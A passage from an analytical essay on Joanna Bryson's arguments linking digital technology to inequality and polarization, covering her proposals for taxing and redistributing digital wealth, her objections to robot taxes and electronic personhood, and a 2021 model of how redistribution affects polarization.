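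Even if the estimate is right, the mechanism differs from the one in the 2020 model. Voters replaced one set of politicians with another, and the study does not show that they did so because dealing with outsiders had become too risky.

### Whether hardship makes people avoid outsiders

Sudden shocks make the order of events clearer than slow trends do. Stewart and colleagues cite research showing that American communities hurt by a surge of Chinese imports became more likely to elect legislators who favoured causes such as restricting immigration. Other studies they cite found that the Great Depression and the 2008 financial crisis increased support for the far right. These results fit the model, but they fit realistic conflict theory equally well, since people who have lost work to foreign competition may simply want less of it.

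Laboratory studies have tested separate pieces of the mechanism. In *To Take a Risk or Not?*, participants made to feel short of resources chose a safe option more often than others did. The introduction to *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality* cites work suggesting the opposite, that behaviour becomes more impulsive and risk-seeking. The S-shaped curve allows for both, as the monthly surveys by de Courson and colleagues suggested, but a theory that allows both needs to predict who will be cautious and who will gamble. *Ingroup favoritism overrides fairness when resources are limited* tested group behaviour more directly. Its participants accepted or rejected unfair divisions between groups, and they favoured their own group more when they had less time. However, a shortage of time in a laboratory is very different from poverty,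 and the paper notes that earlier studies of scarcity and group decisions conflict.

A field study in Bolivia challenges the central assumption of Stewart's model, that outsiders are a risk. Pisor and Gurven (2016), in *Risk buffering and resource access shape valuation of out-group strangers*, studied three populations who live by small-scale farming. People who felt they had less access to resources from outside their area were more generous to strangers from other groups, but not to strangers from their own. Pisor and Gurven reason that a contact elsewhere is insurance against a failed local harvest. Whether outsiders add or reduce risk in a modern economy probably depends on the transaction, since a distant supplier may be useful insurance for a shop, while an unfamiliar business partner could ruin it.

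In the largest experiment, a non-profit gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that the extra money did not change polarization, trust in government or support for democracy. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients felt about 2 points warmer, on a 100-point scale, towards other racial groups. They also felt warmer towards their own group, so the researchers think a better mood explains both changes.

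In the model, once a population has split, improving a few people's finances does not undo the split, which is roughly what the experiment found. The result counts more against the hope that raising some people's incomes will by itself reduce polarization. None of these studies followed people as they fell into hardship to check whether they stopped dealing with outsiders, which is the step the model most depends on.

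### Technology, markets and the turn of 1978

Bryson's account of the first link starts from the barriers that protect local firms. In her 2019 chapter, published by BBVA OpenMind, she presents it as an idea that she and others were still exploring. Suppose a town's mill produces flour for 10 a sack and a better mill far away produces it for 8. If transport costs 3, the town buys locally. If a railway cuts transport to 1, the distant mill can sell at 9, and the local mill closes, as do mills in other towns along the line. Poor information and the difficulty of running a large business also protect local firms. Bryson's late nineteenth-century examples of developments that lowered these barriers are oil, rail, the telegraph, and better shipping and newspaper delivery. Digital networks remove the same kinds of barriers. She writes that when a few providers get all the business, "they will also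 receive all of the wealth".

That last step does not necessarily follow. In the example, customers pay 9 instead of 10, so they receive part of the gain. How much the owners keep depends on whether a rival mill can undercut them, and how unequal households become depends on who owns the shares and on taxation. Cheap communication can also help the poor, as in Bryson's example of farmers who look up prices.

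Bryson writes that inequality and polarization were last as high as they are now just before and after the First World War. Decades of new policy, a financial crisis and another war followed. From 1945 to 1978 both stayed low, while tax rates were around 50%, governments built or completed welfare states, and wages kept pace with productivity. Around 1978 wages levelled off and inequality began to rise. She concludes that such an abrupt shift "looks more like a change in policy than of technology".

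Bryson is probably right about the change of policy, but this weakens her hypothesis about technology. Transport and telephone calls became much cheaper between 1945 and 1978 without a return to nineteenth-century inequality. The web did not yet exist in 1978, so digital networks may have added to inequality later but cannot have started the rise. She is less convincing when she wonders whether policy changed because powerful people in rich countries had seen that the Cold War was ending and no longer feared Communist uprisings. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and few people then expected the Cold War to end soon.

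The evidence is still consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, which Bryson also offers, that new technology concentrates wealth unless government changes to keep up. Comparisons between countries support this version. McCarty notes that other advanced democracies went through many of the same economic shocks as the United States with much smaller increases in inequality. Rich countries have access to much the same technology, so the difference must lie largely in their institutions and policies. The weaker version also fits with polarization rising ten years before top incomes did, because a divided Congress would have been slow to respond. But then part of Bryson's causal chain is reversed, with political division helping to produce the inequality. Her statement that polarization rose across the OECD after 1978 also needs qualifying, since Boxell and colleagues found that hostility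 between partisans fell in half of the countries they studied.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of AI. Bryson finished her chapter in 2018, and the state data of Eldes and colleagues end in 2022, just as chatbots were reaching the public. These studies therefore cannot show whether AI was widening or narrowing gaps in pay and employment by 2025 or 2026. Pay would also be an incomplete test of her hypothesis, because an AI tool could narrow the wage gap by helping weaker workers catch up with stronger ones while a growing share of national income went to the firms that own the tool. Economists call the share that goes to owners rather than workers the capital share. If Bryson is right about how digital markets work, AI should raise the capital share and concentrate it in a few companies, even where wages become more equal.

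## Bryson's proposals for taxing and redistributing digital wealth

If AI raises the share of income that goes to owners, a government that wants to redistribute must be able to tax those owners. Bryson argues that existing taxes miss much of what digital companies gain, because users give them something other than money in exchange for their services.

People who use a free search engine or social network give data and attention in return, an exchange with no stated price. In her 2019 chapter for BBVA OpenMind, Bryson also includes the unpaid work that customers now do for companies, such as bagging their own groceries, entering data at a cash machine and filling in an airline's forms. She compares this to barter, since customers presumably get lower prices in return, but nobody records what either side has given. Because taxes on income and turnover need a recorded amount, she thinks digital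 technology shrinks the part of the economy that governments can tax and redistribute, and that this may be another cause of rising wealth inequality.

Suppose 10 million people in country A use a free video service from a company legally based in country B. Each would pay €60 a year for the service if they had to, and the company would pay €60 for each user's data and attention. Nobody pays anything, so A records no sale and no income. If both sides stated a price, A could charge a 20% sales tax on €600 million and tax its residents on another €600 million of income. The company sells €1 billion of advertising, spends €400 million and declares a profit of €600 million in B, which taxes it at 5% and collects €30 million, while A collects no tax.

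Bryson tends to treat two separate problems as one. Nobody taxes the barter, because it has no price. The advertising is sold at a price, and the profit appears in the company's accounts, but A has no claim on it. For an advertising business, the location of the profit probably matters more than the missing price. The missing price matters more for data that a company collects on speculation, which may earn nothing until someone finds a use for it years later.

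### Taxing what a company is worth

Investors may put a value on such data long before it produces any income, and Bryson would tax that value. Bryson (2016) first made the proposal in a blog post and credited the idea to Rob Calhoun. If economists cannot keep track of where wealth comes from, she wrote, governments can still see "the wealth estimated in a corporation's worth" and tax it directly. In the example, if investors value the company at €10 billion, an annual tax of 1% would raise €100 million. (The rate is only an illustration.)

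At the time, she was "absolutely unconvinced" that automation had much to do with inequality, which she attributed to fiscal policy. She gave technology a larger role in 2019, but the proposal did not need to change because the tax depends on who holds the wealth, regardless of how they acquired it.

Valuation is the main difficulty. The stock market values only listed companies, and taxing only those would give the others a reason to stay private. Share prices also move much more than the cost of running schools. If the company's shares fell by half, the tax would raise only €50 million, although averaging the price over several years would make the drop more gradual. A company that investors value highly but makes no profit would owe the tax without having earned the money to pay it. The tax would also fall on a pension fund's shares at the same rate as on a founder's, so it would redistribute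 imprecisely between people.

Paying the tax in shares would avoid some of this, because a company that hands over 1% of its shares needs neither a valuation nor spare cash. Varoufakis (2024), an economist and former Greek finance minister, starts from nearly the same diagnosis as Bryson, that users and taxpayers help build the capital of technology companies but receive no dividend. He would make the largest companies issue new shares to a public trust, which would pay a dividend to everyone.

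Senator Bernie Sanders proposed something similar for American AI companies in 2026. In reply, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) wrote in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that they did not outright oppose taking the stock but saw better ways to reach the senator's goals. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, prefer to secure the public's standing as a co-owner of AI through a tax. From Bryson's point of view, a drawback of public shareholding is that a government that profits when a company grows may be less willing to regulate it.

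### Sharing the proceeds among countries

A tax on market value would not benefit A if B collected it. Bryson therefore proposes sharing the proceeds among countries according to the amount and value of the data each supplies. In the example, A supplies all the users and would receive all €100 million, or €10 per user.

Amount and value can give different shares, however. Suppose country A has 8 million users who bring in €10 each from advertisers, and a richer country has 2 million who bring in €60 each. A then supplies 80% of the users but only 40% of the revenue. Sharing by users rather than revenue would therefore favour poor countries over rich ones. Her formula leaves this large distributional question open, so any treaty would have to settle it.

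She suggests that large markets such as the European Economic Area make companies pay a fair share in exchange for access to their citizens. This is the most promising part of the scheme, because a company can move its legal seat to a tax haven but not its users. She points out that China has shown that access is not guaranteed, and that blocking foreign companies can help local ones develop. But cutting off a popular service immediately hurts a government's own citizens, and the company's home government may retaliate.

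Governments have already tried a cruder version, the digital services tax, which taxes the revenue a large online company earns from a country's users, wherever the company is legally based. France introduced one at 3% in 2019 and Britain one at 2% in 2020. A 3% tax would give A €30 million from the advertising in the example, and A would not have to value the company or the data. The United States regards these taxes as discrimination against its companies and has threatened tariffs in response. Canada abandoned its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

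In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on an alternative through the OECD. It would let the countries where customers live tax a quarter of the largest multinationals' profits above a 10% margin. This is the closest measure to Bryson's idea that governments have agreed on, although it allocates taxing rights by sales rather than data. It required a treaty that the United States would have to join, and it has never taken effect. The agreement also set a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, which many countries have applied since 2024. In January 2026, the participating governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the minimum tax's main cross-border charges.

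The digital services tax therefore remains an option. *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a survey published in October (Ramzanali 2026), lists it alongside taxes on data, AI revenue and windfall profits. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* instead proposes building on the OECD plan, with a higher minimum rate for the most profitable digital corporations. That would miss many of the most important companies unless the US government gave up the exemption.

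In her May blog post *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, Bryson (2026) sketches a treaty organization designed to avoid this sort of deadlock. She compares the largest digital companies to railways and telephone networks, which governments kept national, and thinks the same rules could apply to finance, pharmaceuticals and consulting. Governments could join and leave quickly. Every region would receive some money in proportion to its data, customers and infrastructure, but members would receive more if they shared the costs of regulation, including the costs of boycotting or penalizing companies that break the rules. In return, companies would get stable costs, laws and access.

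Bryson argues that no single government should have a veto. She suggests that decisions might need the support of governments representing 70% of the population covered, and that countries with more than three times the median population might let their constituent states vote separately. The second rule matters because, with the 70% threshold alone, Germany and France could together block any decision in the European Union, since they have about a third of its people.

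She calls the plan ambitious and asks readers for legal and diplomatic advice. Its weak point is probably that members can leave easily. A government will stay only while the extra money outweighs the drawbacks of penalizing companies that its voters use, and a powerful country could pressure members one at a time, as the United States did with Canada.

### Why she rejects robot taxes and electronic persons

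A robot tax is a tax on machines or on the act of automating work. Bill Gates made the best-known case for one in a 2017 interview. In *Taxing Robots?*, Merler (2017) summarizes his view that a robot doing human work should be taxed like a human.

Bryson objects that AI "is not countable as humans are countable" and that there is no equivalent of horsepower for measuring how many people an algorithm replaces. Suppose an insurer replaces 100 claims clerks with one program that runs on 40 servers. A tax office could count one robot, 40 or 100. If the law counts programs, developers can merge them, and if it counts servers, the company can buy fewer, larger ones. Counting lost jobs works no better, because companies retrain experienced staff in good times and use new technology as an excuse to dismiss them in bad times. The value of human work also changes quickly once a technology has spread.

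Bryson made the same objection when Gates returned to the subject in the summer of 2026. In her August reply, she wrote that he was right to think about redistribution but was trying to push taxes onto robots, "which are uncountable". She would tax the people who make the money, not the machines or the people who use the services. She referred readers to a June post, *Working with giants*, for what she called a better plan.

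Bryson worries more about legal personality for machines than about robot taxes. As early as 2010, she argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* that people fully own robots and should not give them legal or moral responsibility (Bryson, 2010). The question became practical in 2016, when a draft report in the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons". The draft treated personhood and taxation separately, although Bryson describes it as a proposal to tax robots as persons. Electronic personhood was mainly a way to make a robot liable for damage it caused, while the tax ideas concerned automation's effect on public revenue. The accountancy body ACCA (2018) reports that the suggested tax on robots' work was rejected. Parliament's 2017 resolution kept electronic personhood as a long-term possibility, but the EU never made it law. Bryson gives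 part of the credit for that to a 2017 article she wrote with two legal scholars.

To illustrate her argument about liability, suppose a delivery company turned its driving software into an electronic person with €10,000 of its own. If the software caused €1 million of damage, the victim could recover only €10,000, while the company kept the profits from earlier deliveries. The company could move taxable income around in the same way. Companies can already do some of this with subsidiaries, but Bryson argues that electronic persons would greatly magnify the abuse of shell companies. Designers can split or combine software at will, and the resulting legal person might employ no humans. Compulsory insurance would address much of the objection about damages, but it would not stop companies from using electronic persons to avoid tax.

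Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, notes that supporters of legal personality for AI typically argue from usefulness and compare AI systems with corporations. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, raised the idea again in a 2025 discussion paper. As Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025) explains, the commission treats legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties, such as owning property, making contracts and being sued, that can differ between kinds of legal person. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the commission did not think it clear that any current system warranted legal personality, but expected lawmakers to consider it increasingly if the technology advanced fast enough.

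Brensing (2026) goes further and is developing a pilot that would use EU limited companies, arguing that structured cooperation between humans and AI is a more sustainable basis for governance than control. Replying to a similar correspondence in May, Bryson said that the largest AI models are "corporate infrastructure" and that corporations are not people either.

### What economists see in a tax on automation

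Most countries tax wages more heavily than machines, partly because capital can move abroad more easily than workers can. This can make automation profitable even when it is wasteful. Suppose a worker costs a company €40,000 a year, including €10,000 in tax, and an equally productive machine costs €34,000 and bears no tax. The company saves €6,000 by buying the machine, but the government loses €10,000. The country is therefore €4,000 worse off, assuming the worker could earn about the same €30,000 after tax elsewhere.

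One way to correct this is to tax each robot. Another, which Ramzanali lists separately, is to end the tax rules that favour capital over labour. A government can do that without deciding what a robot is, by lowering taxes on wages or by stopping companies from deducting the cost of equipment faster than it wears out. Bryson's objection about counting is therefore strong against a tax per robot but hardly affects equal tax treatment of labour and capital, which would fit well with her own aims.

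Mitha (2017), a former British tax official, compared several ways to tax robots. Governments could tax the notional income of a company's robots, put a levy or a higher sales tax on buying them, or withdraw the tax relief on their purchase. He thought such taxes would replace some lost revenue and slow automation. He also wanted the government to urgently develop a legal definition of robots, but Bryson thinks companies would get around such a definition.

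Bogenschneider (2020) sets out the standard objection to taxing robots: they are more efficient than people and will move to countries that tax them less. This is more convincing for software than for warehouse robots, which have to be near customers. The objection is also weaker against Bryson's scheme, at least where payment depends on access to users.

### Where the money should go

Bryson wants redistribution to pay for work that technology cannot scale up. In her September post, she compares a business that makes a penny from each of half the people on the internet with a carer who spends the whole day looking after one disabled person. With about 6 billion people online, the business makes £30 million. The carer can never serve a thousand people at once, however much society values the work. In her reply to Gates, she adds that carers are "literally breaking their backs", and that industries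 that serve billions must spread enough value to give every job dignity.

Bryson prefers to redistribute wealth through employment and public services, and doubts that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, is a good way to do it. Its supporters often hope to fund it by cutting services that people will need more as life becomes more complex. She also expects recipients would soon take it for granted, as they do rubbish collection. Most importantly, she wants the money to circulate through local communities, where people depend on their neighbours for safety, clean water and education. In the 2019 chapter she recommends higher minimum wages, investment in infrastructure, and short-time working like Germany's in the recession after 2008, when companies could partly lay off staff, who then received partial welfare payments and time to retrain.

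Her case for such spending does not depend on the link between inequality and polarization, but the 2020 paper adds another reason for it. Stewart, McCarty and Bryson recommend a safety net, although their model contains no government, taxes or transfers. They infer that if hardship makes people avoid outsiders, relieving it should help. The inference is reasonable, but a small safety net could make its recipients more cautious, because the poorest people in the model take the risk of dealing with outsiders and those slightly better off avoid it.

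### The 2021 model of redistribution

Stewart and McCarty added redistribution to the model in *Inequality, Identity, and Partisanship* (2021), which they wrote with the biologist Joshua Plotkin and without Bryson. Everyone pays a share t of the benefit B from each interaction into a common fund, which provides public goods for all. In slightly simplified notation, a person ends up with

(1 − t)B + θ, where θ = t(1 − γt)rB̄ − c

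Here B̄ is the average benefit across the population, r is the factor by which public goods multiply the money spent on them, γ is the loss that taxation causes, and c is how far below the threshold of hardship people would be with no public goods. The economic environment θ now depends partly on how people behave. If they stop dealing with outsiders, B̄ falls and the fund shrinks.

In this model, redistribution insures people against a failed deal. With the authors' settings (c = 0.5, r = 1 and γ = 0), the average benefit is 1.2 when everyone deals with willing outsiders. Someone whose deal fails is left with −0.5 if there is no tax, 0.1 if the tax is 50% and 0.58 if it is 90%. A result of 0.1 is still close to the threshold, so failure is still harmful. In the authors' most unequal case, one group earns about a hundred times as much from each deal as the other. At a tax of 50%, a member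 of the richer group would still get more utility from dealing with her own group (1.02) than with outsiders (0.92). By this simple calculation, which is not in the paper, outsiders become the better choice for her only when the tax exceeds about 90%.

In the simulations, increasing redistribution brings first inequality and then polarization down to zero, but preventing polarization takes a high level of redistribution, and an even higher one if taxation itself wastes money. The authors also warn that low or intermediate levels can make things worse than in a good environment that stays fixed whatever people do. When public goods depend on trade, a retreat from outsiders reduces the fund, which makes further retreat more attractive. With a 50% tax, the fallback after a failed deal drops from 0.1 to 0 if everyone stays within their own group. The warning does not mean that a poor and unequal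 society with no redistribution is better off without it.

Redistribution prevents polarization in this model but does not reverse it. As in the 2020 model, a population that has already polarized needs an outside shock or a coordinated change of behaviour to recover, and coordination works only if the economy is good enough. A better economy reduces the number of people who must change together, so redistribution could still help indirectly if it improved people's circumstances.

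The result supports Bryson's preference for acting early, but it is little evidence for or against her particular taxes. The model applies one tax rate to everyone's dealings within a single economy and has no corporations or foreign owners. The scale also differs greatly. A 1% tax on the company in the earlier example would give country A €10 a year per user, while redistribution in the model stops polarization only when it takes a large share of everyone's earnings.
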